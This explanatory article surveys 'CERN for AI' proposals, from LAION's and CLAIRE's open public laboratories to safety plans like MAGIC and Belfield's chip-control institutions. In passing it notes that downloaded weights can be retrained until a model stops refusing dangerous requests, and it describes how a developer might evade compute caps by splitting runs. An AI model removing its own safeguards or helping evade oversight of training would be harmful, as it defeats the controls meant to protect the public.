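# Proposals for a "CERN for AI" from public-interest and safety advocates

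## What CERN is and what "a CERN for AI" has meant

"CERN for AI" is a common name for proposals for governments to pool money, computers and researchers in a joint artificial intelligence institution. The name refers to CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. Researchers, think tanks and politicians have used it since 2017, mostly in Europe, for two quite different plans. Public-interest advocates want an open laboratory that would free universities and smaller firms from dependence on a few large companies. Safety advocates want several states to develop the most powerful AI together, under tight security, because they fear that companies or countries racing one another will cause a catastrophe. Some safety advocates would also ban such work everywhere else.

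### A laboratory under a treaty

CERN's founders wanted to stop the drain of scientists to America that had begun during the Second World War and to help unite post-war Europe, according to CERN's *Our History*. In December 1951 a meeting of UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, adopted the first resolution on a European council for nuclear research. Twelve states signed the founding treaty, CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953), which came into force on 29 September 1954.

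The states jointly paid mainly for machinery. A particle accelerator drives tiny pieces of matter to enormous speeds and makes them collide, so physicists can study what comes out. The big ones cost more than any one European country would pay. The London think tank Chatham House noted in a 2024 essay on whether the model would suit AI that more than 10,000 scientists and engineers, from hundreds of universities and laboratories, worked for a decade to design and build the largest, the Large Hadron Collider.

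Under the Convention, each member state contributes in proportion to its national income and has one vote in the governing council, however much it pays. Admitting a new member requires the consent of all existing members. Staff may not take instructions from any government. CERN's seat is in Geneva, where it still has its main site.

Two further rules, both in Article II, matter most for the argument about AI. CERN "shall have no concern with work for military requirements", and the results of its work "shall be published or otherwise made generally available". Both rules are in the copy of the original treaty from FCDO (1960), the British foreign ministry. CERN applies the second rule strictly in its current Open Science Policy, which requires all its scientific publications to be immediately free for anyone to read and reuse.

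The only provision for secrecy, in Article III, lets a member state withhold information from CERN if it believes that sharing it would harm its own security. The provision gives CERN no right to keep its own findings secret.

The states also did not give CERN a legal monopoly. Nothing in the Convention stops members or anyone else from building a rival accelerator. Under Article II, CERN is to cooperate with the laboratories of its member states and avoid duplicating their research. CERN's largest machines have no equal because they are so expensive.

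### Why AI advocates turn to governments

An AI model of the kind behind today's chatbots consists mostly of numbers called weights, often hundreds of billions of them. Computers set these weights in a training run. They feed the model huge quantities of text, images or other data, measure the error in its output, and adjust every weight slightly to reduce that error, repeating the process an enormous number of times. The resulting weights are stored in a file that is easy to copy. Anyone who has them can run the model or alter it, for instance by training it further until it no longer refuses dangerous requests.

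A model has open weights if its developer lets anyone download them. LAION uses "open source" to mean more than this. It wants the training data and code to be public too, so that researchers can find out what a model learned and what it learned from. Open Future's *LAION petitions for a European public AI mission* (2023) describes LAION, a German association, as best known for LAION-5B, a dataset for training image generators. A frontier model is a general-purpose model among the most capable of its time. Models lose this status quickly, and OpenAI's GPT-4, the frontier model LAION had in mind in 2023, lost it long ago.

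Training runs need specialised chips, which engineers call accelerators, though they are unrelated to CERN's particle accelerators. The size of a training run is usually measured by its total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP. In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) suggested 10²⁴ FLOP as the size above which only a single international institution should be allowed to train. A chip performing 400 trillion operations a second would need about 80 years for a run of that size. A hundred thousand such chips, sharing the work perfectly, would finish in seven hours. The largest runs now use far more than 10²⁴ FLOP.

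LAION also asked for 100,000 chips in its petition, *Securing Our Digital Future* (2023), and the European Commission, the EU's executive, later planned the same number for each of its "AI gigafactories". The Commission's *EU launches InvestAI initiative to mobilise €200 billion of investment* (2025) set out a €20 billion fund for four such sites, or €5 billion a site from the fund alone. Hausenloy and colleagues quote an estimate by Lennart Heim, a researcher on computing power, that fewer than 100 actors in the world, and probably about 30, could gather enough chips to train a state-of-the-art model. The estimate dates from 2023, when training runs were smaller.

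The case for public money resembles the one physicists made around 1950. The Center for Future Generations' *CERN for AI*, a report from a Brussels think tank, judged the investment too large for any single European government or company. In heise online's *Top researchers on the AI Act*, some AI scientists limit the CERN analogy to buying and running the hardware. They argue that research groups in many places could then apply for time on the machine, as they would at an ordinary computing centre.

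The comparison is imperfect because CERN's founders did not have to catch up with companies that already owned bigger accelerators. In AI, private firms already own most of the expensive machines. A government that pays for a public one must therefore decide whether to compete with those firms, study their models or shut down part of their work, and CERN's history is no guide to that choice.

### How the phrase spread

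Accounts differ on who first called for a CERN for AI. *A survey of the European Union's artificial intelligence ecosystem* (2021) credits only the American cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who wanted an international collaboration on CERN's scale that would share its results globally. CLAIRE, a network of European AI laboratories since renamed CAIRNE, says the idea has been a signature element of its vision since 2018. But CLAIRE's *CERN for AI* page lists articles and reports going back to 2017, before the network existed, including Marcus's essay in the *New York Times* that July. Marcus has the better claim to the first call, and CLAIRE turned the idea into a European plan. CLAIRE's *A European Vision for AI* describes centres of excellence across the continent and a central hub with "Google-scale" computers, where researchers would work for limited periods before returning home.

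The phrase took on its second meaning in 2023, after ChatGPT and GPT-4 had made AI a political subject. LAION opened its petition on 29 March, shortly after an open letter had called for a moratorium on training more powerful systems. LAION rejected the moratorium as misguided because a slowdown might leave the field to secretive companies and states, and proposed a large public laboratory instead. The petition received 3,627 signatures.

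Within months, people who shared the letter signatories' worries were also using CERN as a model. In July, *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) outlined an "AI Safety Project" modeled on CERN and ITER, the international fusion reactor project in France. It would bring leading experts together to research how to make advanced AI systems reliable and harder to misuse, with access to companies' models by agreement. In October, Hausenloy and colleagues went much further, proposing a consortium called MAGIC that would be the only place where anyone could legally develop advanced AI.

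By then people were already mixing the two meanings. CLAIRE's list, which appears under an appeal to create a CERN for AI now, includes an interview with a LAION co-founder from 21 June 2023 and a set of questions and answers on catastrophic AI risks, dated 24 June, by Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian AI pioneer. Chatham House's essay likewise puts Marcus, Holger Hoos of CLAIRE and Ian Hogarth, then chair of Britain's AI Safety Institute, under one heading. Hoos hoped for a "beacon" to attract talent, while Hogarth wanted research in a controlled and centralised environment. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) explicitly sets out a range of possible objectives, from supplying computers to any large AI project, through work on clean energy and medicine, to concentrating frontier development in one institution to make it safer.

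European politicians then took up the phrase, mainly in its first sense. In July 2024, Ursula von der Leyen proposed a European AI Research Council in *Europe's Choice* (2024), her programme for a second term as president of the European Commission. The council would pool resources in a way "similar to the approach taken with CERN". She did not use the phrase "CERN for AI" there, but the Center for Future Generations (2024) applied it to her plan in September. In February 2025 she used it herself to describe the gigafactories, which she called a public-private partnership "akin to a CERN for AI". In the *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit* (2025), delivered in Paris the same day, she spoke of wanting to "replicate the success story" of CERN. In seven months the comparison had moved from a research council to computing centres in which private investors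 would hold a stake, which CERN's treaty does not provide for.

Most recently, on 2 December 2026, seven European countries launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), a non-profit laboratory for open research. *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026), the Élysée's announcement, justifies it with the long-standing argument that no European country or company can assemble the necessary resources alone.

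### A lab that opens AI up and a lab that contains it

The name "CERN for AI" covers two kinds of plans. A *public-interest proposal*, such as LAION's or CLAIRE's, is a plan for a publicly funded AI laboratory meant mainly to spread access and reduce dependence on companies. A *safety joint project* is a plan for several states to develop advanced AI together, under tight security, mainly to prevent catastrophe. MAGIC is the most drastic example.

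Each family of proposals borrows a different part of CERN's model. The public-interest proposals keep the publishing rule and the idea of a large machine shared by many scientists. Openness is much of their purpose, as it was of CERN's. Safety joint projects keep the treaty, the pooling of money and talent among states, and above all the concentration of rare equipment under one authority. Hausenloy and colleagues cite CERN as a precedent because it "retains exclusive access" to its facilities. But MAGIC's *exclusivity* means that its members would make it illegal for others to build comparable models. CERN is a weak precedent for that rule because it only decides who uses its own machines, as any laboratory does.

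The stricter safety plans have to give up CERN's rule of publishing its results. At MAGIC, reviewers would vet research before scientists could share it, even with colleagues from the member states. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) has a milder plan, for joint research on AI safety alone, but still calls for careful limits on membership and for information security because of dual use, meaning that the same knowledge can serve harmless and harmful ends. CERN's physicists can publish what they find because they stay away from weapons work. A general-purpose model is harder to separate from harmful uses, since the weights that help a hospital may also help somebody plan a cyberattack.

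The families overlap. LAION's petition asks for safety laboratories with graded security levels, like those in biology, for high-risk work. MAGIC's designers promise to share medical and scientific breakthroughs among all members. The AI Safety Project of 2023 would neither publish frontier models nor ban anyone else's. The families differ most clearly on what to do with a new model when nobody yet knows how dangerous it is. LAION would release models by default and reserve secure laboratories for exceptions, while MAGIC would release nothing until its scientists had shown that it was safe.

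People who support a "CERN for AI" can want incompatible things. A university researcher who signed LAION's petition would expect to be able to download the weights of the laboratory's frontier models. A supporter of MAGIC would expect those weights to stay on machines with no internet connection, and would expect a law forbidding universities to train anything as large. If the laboratory released its weights, the researcher would get what she was promised, but the MAGIC supporter would see the release as the accident the laboratory was meant to prevent.

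## The public-interest proposals of LAION, CAIRNE and their allies

### LAION's public supercomputer

The people behind LAION knew from their own work that public computers had fallen far behind private ones. The association had seven founders, including Christoph Schuhmann, a computer science teacher in Hamburg, and Jenia Jitsev, who led a research group at the supercomputing centre in Jülich, in western Germany. Hahn, in *Open-source AI*, put the wider community at about 20,000 people.

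By 2023, LAION and its partners had built open equivalents of CLIP, a commercial OpenAI model that matches pictures with the words that describe them. The first version of the image generator Stable Diffusion relied on CLIP. OpenAI never published CLIP's training data, so LAION and its partners collected their own, trained their models at Jülich, and released both the data and the models, which they named openCLIP. Outside researchers could then examine the pictures from which a model had learned its biases, and change the training.

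Jülich's largest computer, JUWELS, had about 4,000 accelerators. Jitsev thought such machines were too small for the kind of research that Google and Meta were doing. In March 2023 LAION therefore petitioned for a publicly funded facility with at least 100,000 accelerators. It addressed the petition to the European Union, the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia, and the copy on LAION's site adds "other willing countries". Specialists in machine learning and supercomputing would run the facility, and "democratically elected institutions" in the participating countries would oversee it.

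The facility would train GPT-4-class models on text, sound, video and program code, and release the weights together with the training data. Small companies and public bodies would fine-tune these models, training them a little further on their own material. A town council, for example, could adapt one to its planning files and keep both the files and the adapted model on its own computers. Alek Tarkowski of Open Future noted that LAION wanted democracy in two senses, through public oversight of the work and free access to the results.

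LAION's petition was vague about how the facility would be run. Schuhmann gave more detail in an interview with Smith (2023), *'Combat godlike AI with benevolent godlike AI'*. He wanted politicians and scientists to elect a board "without years of bureaucracy", made up of AI professors, open-source researchers and people from mid-sized businesses. The board would decide quickly who could use the machines, as long as applicants passed "basic security checks". This arrangement is looser than the petition's wording suggests, since voters would be two steps away from the board and businesses would have seats on it.

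Schuhmann put the cost at between $1 billion and $5 billion. A LAION slide deck gives about $5 billion for 100,000 chips, or $50,000 a chip. The low end of Schuhmann's range would have allowed only $10,000 a chip for hardware, building and network combined. A leading accelerator alone cost more than that in 2023, so the higher figure is more credible.

LAION aimed for 10,000 signatures, according to The Decoder's *LAION urges open AI models with continued rapid innovation*, but its petition closed with 3,627. The record on openPetition is inconsistent about whether LAION submitted the petition. The timeline gives 1 June 2023 as the date of submission, but a status line says the petitioner did not hand it in, and the last stage is marked "failed". LAION most likely never delivered the petition, since signing stayed open until 28 June and a submission on 1 June would have had an unfinished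 count.

LAION later wrote an open letter about the EU's rules for open-source AI and kept training the models it could afford. The Decoder's *LAION releases new open source models and calls for EU regulations* describes two small language models, the larger with about 7 billion parameters. LAION published their training data too, as it had wanted the public facility to do for models comparable to GPT-4.

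### CLAIRE's network and hub

CLAIRE's plan is five years older. Three professors, Holger Hoos, Morten Irgens and Philipp Slusallek, wrote CLAIRE's founding document in 2018. About 600 AI researchers backed the plan at its launch that June, and more than 2,100 experts had backed it within ninety days, according to CLAIRE's June 2023 statement *AI made in Europe*. Nine EU governments had also expressed support by then.

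The plan has three layers. The bottom layer is a network of existing and new laboratories, which would agree on the research questions worth a joint effort. In the middle layer, some of these laboratories would become regional centres of excellence. The top layer is the hub, which would have a very large computer centre, robotics laboratories, test sites for self-driving vehicles and automated experiments, and a store of datasets open to researchers across Europe.

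The hub would employ programmers and technicians, but all its scientists would be visitors. CLAIRE explains in a short summary that the founders feared a hub with its own professors would take them from the universities it was supposed to help. In the same summary, the founders put the total funding at about ten times that of an EU "Flagship", a ten-year research programme of about €1 billion. That implies roughly €10 billion over at least ten years, from the EU, national governments and industry.

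CLAIRE's aim was broader than that of LAION, which wanted open models as good as the companies' best. CLAIRE wanted a place for research across all of AI, and its founders list machine learning as one field among many, alongside planning, robotics, computer vision and automated reasoning. Unlike a language model, which produces a likely answer with no guarantee that it is correct, an automated reasoning program derives conclusions by the rules of logic, so a person or another program can check every step. Engineers use such programs to prove that a chip design has no errors.

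CLAIRE's *FAQ* predicts that the next leap in AI will come from combining machine learning with automated reasoning. For instance, a learned model might propose a treatment plan and a reasoning program might check it against every known drug interaction. CLAIRE argued that Europe was strong in both fields and that the large AI initiatives elsewhere were neglecting the connection between them. CLAIRE was right about the method, but it did not remain a European speciality. Companies have since adopted it, most visibly in mathematics, where AI models now write proofs that a computer checks line by line.

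After ChatGPT's release, CLAIRE's leaders grew more impatient and their plan more expensive. In the statement of June 2023, they judged that EU investment in AI had mostly failed because officials had spread it over many modest projects and hoped that coordination would turn these into something large. Hoos and Irgens repeated this criticism that autumn, citing "a lack of scale and focus". In November, CLAIRE and euRobotics, an association of robotics researchers and companies, proposed a "moonshot" to give Europeans trustworthy alternatives to foreign companies' generative AI systems by the end of the decade, including systems safe enough to control robots. A CERN for AI would be the centre of the effort.

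CLAIRE and euRobotics' *Moonshot in Artificial Intelligence* (2023) puts the cost at roughly €100 billion of public money from 2024 to 2029, or €16.7 billion a year. In 2018 CLAIRE had in mind about €1 billion a year. The two associations defended the new sum by comparing it with other large public programmes and gave no budget for chips, buildings or salaries, so it is best read as a statement of ambition. The goal had also changed, from a research institution, which can succeed by making discoveries, to finished systems that hospitals and factories would choose over American ones. This brought CLAIRE closer to LAION. However, CLAIRE promised "European democratic control" of these systems without promising that everyone could download them, and a government can have such control over a model it does not release.

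Hoos and Irgens are now chair and deputy chair of the association, which has been renamed CAIRNE. In February 2026, the date given in CESAER's *Europe needs a pan-European research centre for artificial intelligence* (2026), they renewed the call and asked a coalition of willing states to found the laboratory by treaty.

### Allies in Brussels and Bologna

Others have proposed narrower or looser versions. In 2024 the European Commission's scientific advisers suggested a "CERN for AI in Science", according to *Towards a European large scale initiative on artificial intelligence* by CEPS, a Brussels think tank. CEPS grouped that idea with CLAIRE's moonshot and a proposed fund for public digital infrastructure, then sketched its own possible European initiative for trustworthy AI.

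*AI That Works for You*, a petition that opened in December 2025, centres on a public-private investment fund that would pay for the laboratory, build data centres and back start-ups, with Norway's pension fund as a model. The public money requested is $100–200 billion in one version of the text and up to $300 billion in another. Private investors would supply more than half of the total, so this plan is the furthest of the proposals from a publicly controlled laboratory.

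The physicist and Nobel laureate Giorgio Parisi and Pierluigi Contucci, a professor in Bologna, presented a proposal for a European CERN for AI at a meeting in Bologna on 9 October 2025. The original text is *A Manifesto for the creation of a European Center for AI* by Contucci, Parisi and colleagues (2025). In August 2026 Italian media reported that a Nobel laureate had proposed such a center. Zazoom's *Una proposta innovativa* (2026), which reproduces the opening of a column from a Bergamo news site, identifies him as Parisi.

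They want a small permanent staff, visiting scientists, and computing power that grows in steps, partly on machines Europe already has. The centre's main job would be to find out why AI models work. The manifesto compares this to thermodynamics, the theory of heat that helped engineers improve the steam engine. Contucci and Parisi also say the centre should prefer open-source development "when it does not endanger the public", a condition LAION did not attach to its models in general. That condition may help explain why Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, who all warn of catastrophe from AI, signed alongside Yann LeCun, who thinks such fears are overblown.

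The Italian research minister, Anna Maria Bernini, fully supported the idea at a debate in February 2026 at the Accademia dei Lincei, Italy's national academy. The manifesto does not give a cost. Tremolada asked in *What will the European Research Centre on Artificial Intelligence look like?* who would pay and which countries would give up some control over their own research. The manifesto's promoters have not yet answered publicly.

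### The argument from dependence

These plans differ in size and purpose, but the case for most of them rests on the same four claims:

1. AI is becoming infrastructure, something on which most other activities depend.
2. A few companies control it.
3. Neither regulation nor competition will end that control.
4. A large enough public institution would.

CLAIRE has compared AI with electricity, and LAION wanted to provide its supercomputer to companies and researchers "like roads". Hoos and Irgens, in *The European Commission is playing with words*, call AI "vital infrastructure" and Europe a "technological vassal" of American firms. The comparison is fair but limited, because countries import much of their infrastructure without alarm. Few build their own gas turbines or airliners, and those that buy them still have electricity and air travel. Some Italian industrialists would rather put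 the effort into using AI. Il Sole 24 Ore's *AI, dal Cern europeo a un ecosistema per la manifattura* (2026) argues for turning research into applications in manufacturing, where Europe already has customers and know-how.

CLAIRE answers that AI systems, unlike turbines, carry values, and that this matters in schools, hospitals and police work. Schuhmann had a more practical worry. Most customers reach a commercial model through an API, a connection for sending requests to the company's computers. The company can change the model overnight without telling them, or switch it off, whereas an imported turbine keeps turning even if its maker loses interest. Schuhmann's point is stronger because it holds even for a customer who shares the company's values.

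LAION had good evidence of the companies' power in 2023. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, design and training data, so independent researchers had little to work with. Public computing has grown since then, but so has private computing. In *Ricerca e democrazia nell'epoca delle Big Tech* (2026), Gruppo 2003, an association of Italian scientists, counts 19 publicly supported "AI Factories" in 16 EU countries, including a €290 million supercomputer due to be installed in Bologna. It finds that the public machines are still orders of magnitude (at least a hundredfold) smaller than the private ones.

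Control is less complete than these figures suggest, because some companies give their models' weights away. Meta released LLaMA's weights first to researchers and later to almost anyone. A hospital that runs such a model on its own server avoids the overnight change that worried Schuhmann, but still depends on the company to release the next version. Since companies seldom publish their training data, scientists gain much less from these releases than users do. Open weights therefore weaken the case for a public laboratory that serves businesses, but have little effect on the case for one that serves science.

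CLAIRE argued in 2023 that regulation without innovation would fail, and Tarkowski also wanted governments to build alternatives as well as write rules. They reason that laws can restrain existing suppliers but not create new ones. LAION adds in its slides that competition may not create them either. It estimates that GPT-4 cost more than $100 million to train, which a developer can earn back only by selling worldwide. Few newcomers can do that, and each generation of models has raised the cost of entering the market.

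Yet there are stronger kinds of regulation than those LAION and CLAIRE considered. In the extracts that Lockwood published in *The National Security Case for Public AI*, the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, an American policy institute, uses "public AI" to mean both publicly owned computers and models and rules like those governments impose on water and power companies. Such a regulator could require stable service, fair prices and notice before a model changes. Chatham House suggested that a CERN for AI could negotiate access for researchers to the companies' models and compare the models' safety and biases, which would cost far less than training rival models. It also doubted that the companies' voluntary promises of such access would mean much without a law behind them.

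LAION and CLAIRE dismiss regulation too quickly. It could remove much of the harm they describe, at least where the regulator has power over the company. European governments have less of that power because the company may be in California and may withdraw a product rather than comply. The argument from dependence is therefore strongest for countries without a leading AI company of their own and weaker for the United States, although LAION addressed both.

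### Whether a public laboratory would end the dependence

The argument depends most on the last of the four claims, which its defenders have done the least to support. A public laboratory reduces dependence only if people use what it makes, and most users want a model about as good as the best. LAION's target was GPT-4, but the companies would have moved on from it by the time governments had agreed on a site. The Centre for Future Generations' *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI* estimates that a laboratory able to compete by 2026 would need some 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 "superchips". Each superchip contains two accelerators, for a total of 400,000, four times LAION's number. Each accelerator is also several times as fast as the chips of 2023.

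Hahn reported a forecast by the AI company Anthropic that the big firms' lead might become impossible to overcome from 2025 or 2026, and LAION took that as a reason to hurry. Anyone who accepted the forecast now has reason to doubt the plan.

One way out is to lower the target. A crop scientist or a town council may be well served by a model two years behind the best, provided it is free, stable and open to inspection. This works for many ordinary tasks, but not for those that only the newest models can do, and it doesn't help researchers who want to study the most capable systems. The other way out is to stop following the companies. Contucci and colleagues want small teams to look for models that need less data and computing power. In September 2026 the University of Perugia held a conference in Gubbio on such unconventional routes, free of the demand that research reach the market within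 three years, as Umbria 24's *Un Cern dell'intelligenza artificiale* (2026) reports. Universities are good at this kind of search. But if they publish a more efficient method, the companies can adopt it the same week and run it on far bigger machines, so Europe might remain as dependent as before even though science would gain.

LAION faced the charge of imitation most directly because it aimed to build an open replica. Schuhmann believed that published work on other models revealed enough of the method. He started from the 1.5 trillion tokens, or fragments of text, that Meta used for LLaMA, assumed about ten times as many for GPT-4, and added images. Jitsev was more careful and called much of what people said about GPT-4's design speculation. A copy inherits the original's weaknesses, including its heavy use of electricity and other people's data. Copying is still a reasonable plan for a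 laboratory that studies AI, because researchers can take a copy apart, as they could with openCLIP, but it is a poor way to overtake other developers.

Private companies could also profit from a public laboratory. Stability AI sold products based on Stable Diffusion, which was built using LAION's free dataset, and the company's head of strategy, David Ha, supported the petition. A public laboratory that gives away finished models relieves every AI business of its largest expense, and it cannot stop Google or Microsoft from downloading them too. LAION's comparison with roads is a reasonable reply. Haulage firms profit from motorways, but the public still pays for them because everyone else can use them too. A free model is also worth most to those who could never have trained one. Contucci and Parisi propose a separate foundation to handle joint projects and intellectual property with companies,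 and to protect young firms from early takeovers. Kettmaier (2026), in *Il CERN dell'intelligenza artificiale non è un centro di ricerca*, argues that the purpose of such an institution is to settle who owns and governs the infrastructure and which communities benefit.

CLAIRE's favourite precedent is the public effort to sequence the human genome, which began in 1990, eight years before Celera was founded. CLAIRE reverses this order, describing the project as a massive response by governments to Celera's attempt to sequence human DNA for profit, made so that the knowledge would belong to everyone. A public AI laboratory would not have that head start and would begin years behind private companies. The genome also had to be sequenced only once, and scientists still use the public sequence, with later corrections. Hardly anyone still wants the language models of 2023, so a government that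 pays for a public AI laboratory has to be ready to pay again for every new generation of models.

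## The safety proposals for one secure international project

A public laboratory of the kind LAION proposes would have to keep up with the companies, while safety advocates would rather slow the companies down or take the most dangerous work away from them. They fear a system nobody can control, or terrorists with a new weapon. Their plans range from an institute that only studies other people's models to a guarded site with a legal monopoly on advanced AI.

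### How MAGIC would work

The Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), which Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis designed, is at the strict end of that range. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no agreed definition, but the term usually refers to a system that can do most of the work a skilled person can do.

Hausenloy and colleagues object to leaving safety tests until after training. A model's abilities can grow quickly during a run, so a test at the end may come too late. Governments regulate new biological weapons before anyone engineers them. Inspectors would have to watch the training and be able to stop it. Hausenloy and colleagues think this is possible only at a single site, with the same work banned everywhere else. MAGIC would therefore be exclusive, focused on safety, secure, and collective, meaning that many states would support it and share its benefits.

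The ban depends on two thresholds, both measured in the total FLOP of a training run. Above the lower "Frontier Threshold", for which Hausenloy and colleagues give no figure, a developer would have to accept closer monitoring, stringent reporting and regular audits under its own country's law. Above the higher "Horizon Threshold" of 10²⁴ FLOP, only MAGIC could legally carry out the run. Specialised systems for reading medical scans or spotting fraud would continue as before.

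MAGIC's cap would have set the industry back a generation. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train and GPT-4 about 2 × 10²⁵, according to Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), and the cap lies between the two. GPT-4 had been on sale for seven months when the MAGIC plan came out, and training it again would have taken 20 times the permitted compute. That same month, the United States set a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, but only for reporting.

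To enforce the cap, member states would order cloud companies to refuse any training run that exceeds it. These companies already track the size of their customers' jobs, so Hausenloy and colleagues expect that governments would need no new domestic monitoring system. A developer might try to evade the cap by splitting a run among several providers so that none of them saw the whole. Belfield cites an experiment in which a small model took 1.7 to 2.3 times as long to train this way. A government determined to cheat might still accept that delay, though a company in a hurry would not want it.

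A government could also buy its own chips. In 2023 almost any company could order Nvidia's best accelerators, and no authority recorded where they went. MAGIC's members would set up a chip directory and refuse to export the chips, their designs and the equipment to make them to countries that did not join or broke the rules.

Hausenloy and colleagues chose to limit computing power because chips are physical objects and every kind of AI needs them. They admit that this works only while computing power remains a good guide to what a model can do, and better training methods weaken that link. If better methods halved the computation needed for a given ability each year, a company could train a model equal to GPT-4 under the cap after a little more than four years. MAGIC would respond by lowering the cap, but each cut would bring more laboratories under the ban and make illegal training runs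 easier to hide. A cap on training also cannot remove open weights that people have already downloaded, and altering a finished model takes far less computing power than training it.

Scientists in the MAGIC consortium would start with models about as capable as GPT-4 and change the design until people could understand its workings and set firm limits on its behaviour. A new design would have to match existing models and be provably safe before they slowly made it more capable. If the proof failed, they would stop building until there was new evidence or a breakthrough. The first useful products would probably be narrow scientific systems, such as successors to AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins.

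Safer designs are likely to perform worse for the same money, a handicap known as a "safety tax". Unsafe products therefore win in a competitive market, which is the proposal's main economic reason for forbidding competition. MAGIC would also vet research, because a method that improves safety there could be dangerous elsewhere. For example, a method that got the same ability out of a smaller model would be good for safety at MAGIC, but an outsider could apply it to the largest existing models and make them much more powerful.

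The proposal then depends on what counts as proof. *Taking control*, which Miotti wrote for the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted in November 2023 but which is now dated 2025, gives some examples. A developer might have to show how its system reaches conclusions, or that getting round its safeguards would cost an attacker more than $100,000. But Miotti concedes that experts do not know how to demonstrate safety in the sense he wants, so MAGIC could be stuck at the level of GPT-4 for many years. Miotti would see that as the rule working, though a country that had joined in the hope of new medicines and faster growth might disagree.

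Security would resemble that of a nuclear weapons programme. Scientists would work in separate groups on isolated machines, undergo background checks and "lifestyle monitoring", and could go to prison for leaking. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest Singapore as a site because it has good relations with both the United States and China. They argue that large projects can stay secret, citing the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb, on which 130,000 people worked. Belfield points instead to Klaus Fuchs, who passed that project's secrets to the Soviet Union. Fuchs's case is the better guide here, because someone could steal MAGIC's most valuable product as a computer file.

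Miotti's paper also proposes an emergency system for MAGIC. Regulators would watch for signs of danger, raise an alarm, and then halt a training run or withdraw a model from the public. They would hold regular drills, for example by having OpenAI take ChatGPT offline for a few minutes. In this version MAGIC would build the most powerful AI and also limit what others may build, by setting the threshold for the ban and certifying the national regulators who judge smaller projects.

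The designers acknowledge several other weaknesses. A single centre might make slower progress on safety than many independent groups. They mention a network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories as an alternative, citing Yoshua Bengio, but it would be harder to guard. They also say they do not address the political feasibility of a moratorium or the laws needed to enforce it. They imagine that the United States and a few other countries would each ban large runs at home and later turn the bans into a treaty. Under Miotti's timetable, most of the major AI powers would have signed within a year of the British summit. No country has adopted such a cap.

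### Institutes that study models or pass them on

The AI Safety Project of 2023 is one of the milder proposals, because it would study companies' frontier models without building its own. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* distinguishes two kinds of research by the access they need. Researchers can test a model for dangerous abilities through an API. Mechanistic interpretability, which traces the calculations inside a model, requires the weights, but researchers can often learn enough from an older model. A company could therefore cooperate without handing over the weights of its newest model. It would still take a commercial risk, since a rival that collects enough of a model's answers can use them to train an imitation.

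The project might also draw safety researchers away from the companies, where they are best placed to notice trouble early. The 2023 paper proposes letting them hold posts in both places. Chatham House adds that such an institute would probably not control the most capable systems, so it would learn about dangers late and only if the companies told it. This is a serious limit, because if its scientists discovered that a new model could help an amateur make a nerve agent, they could warn the company and publish advice on safeguards but could not stop the release.

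Gary Marcus wanted a second body alongside his CERN for AI, a neutral, non-profit International Agency for AI. In the autumn of 2023 he was pleased that Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and others now favoured safety reviews before release, licences for developers and more money for safety research. Reviews and licences are tools for a regulator, and a research institute can operate without them. Separating the regulator from the research institute has an advantage over MAGIC's arrangement, because the people judging a model would have no stake in having built it.

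*International Institutions for Advanced AI* also describes a Frontier AI Collaborative, which would obtain powerful AI models and distribute them to countries that the market serves badly. It could buy access to models from companies, pay companies to develop suitable ones, or build its own. One precedent is Gavi, the partnership that negotiates bulk purchases of vaccines for poor countries. The Collaborative's models could also protect people, for example by finding and repairing security holes in power grids before attackers used them, or by helping experts study threats before other AI systems posed them.

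A model that can find security holes for repair can also find them for an attacker. The more widely the Collaborative shares such a model, the more likely it is to spread the danger the model was meant to reduce. The 2023 paper leaves open whether a workable balance between sharing and security is possible. It suggests excluding states likely to use the technology for non-peaceful ends, or admitting only those that accept common safety rules.

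### Belfield's four institutions

Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, wrote his plan in September 2024 and posted it online the following year. The plan gives four separate institutions the tasks that MAGIC would combine. The first three would check developers or control their supplies, and only the fourth would build frontier models.

| Institution | Model | First step | Last step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
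| National regulators | Rules for other hazardous industries | Companies assess the risks before a large training run | Regulators decide whether a high-risk model may go on sale |
| International AI Agency | The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites | Government institutes test new models and share results | Inspectors visit data centres |
| Secure Chips Agreement | The Non-Proliferation Treaty on nuclear weapons | A register tracks every advanced AI chip | Members refuse to sell such chips to countries the agency has not approved |
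| US-led allied partnership | The programme that developed the F-35 fighter | Governments and companies jointly train one frontier model | The partnership absorbs rival projects and negotiates checks with adversaries |

The scheme depends on controlling access to chips. To get the newest ones, a country would have to regulate its developers to the agency's standard, and a developer would have to obey the regulator. Belfield also wants the chips themselves to help with enforcement. A server could send a chip a coded message and time the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, the reply from a chip smuggled to another continent would arrive too late. Other chips might start a large run only after every partner had approved it with a digital key, which would give each partner a veto.

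The allied partnership would build systems "all the way up to and including" AGI. It would begin by promising to buy an upcoming generation of chips, since companies would already have ordered the current one. It would use these chips to train a pilot model, testing it before, during and after the run. If the pilot went well, the governments would pay for a larger machine and a larger model, as CERN's members paid for one accelerator after another. Companies would be partners and could make a profit.

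Belfield would allow private companies to train frontier models, but chip makers would sell their best chips to the partnership first, and perhaps eventually only to the partnership, until the next generation was ready. Licensed users could buy them after that, so companies trying to compete would have to use older chips. The result might be close to MAGIC's monopoly, though governments would achieve it through purchasing.

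Belfield argues for pooling money because he forecasts that only the richest companies and states could afford to build frontier AI alone. He estimated that by 2030 a frontier training run might use about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, ten thousand times as much as GPT-4, on tens of millions of chips drawing as much electricity as a city of a million people. The total investment would be hundreds of billions of dollars. He says his plans would make much less sense if progress stopped depending on ever larger machines.

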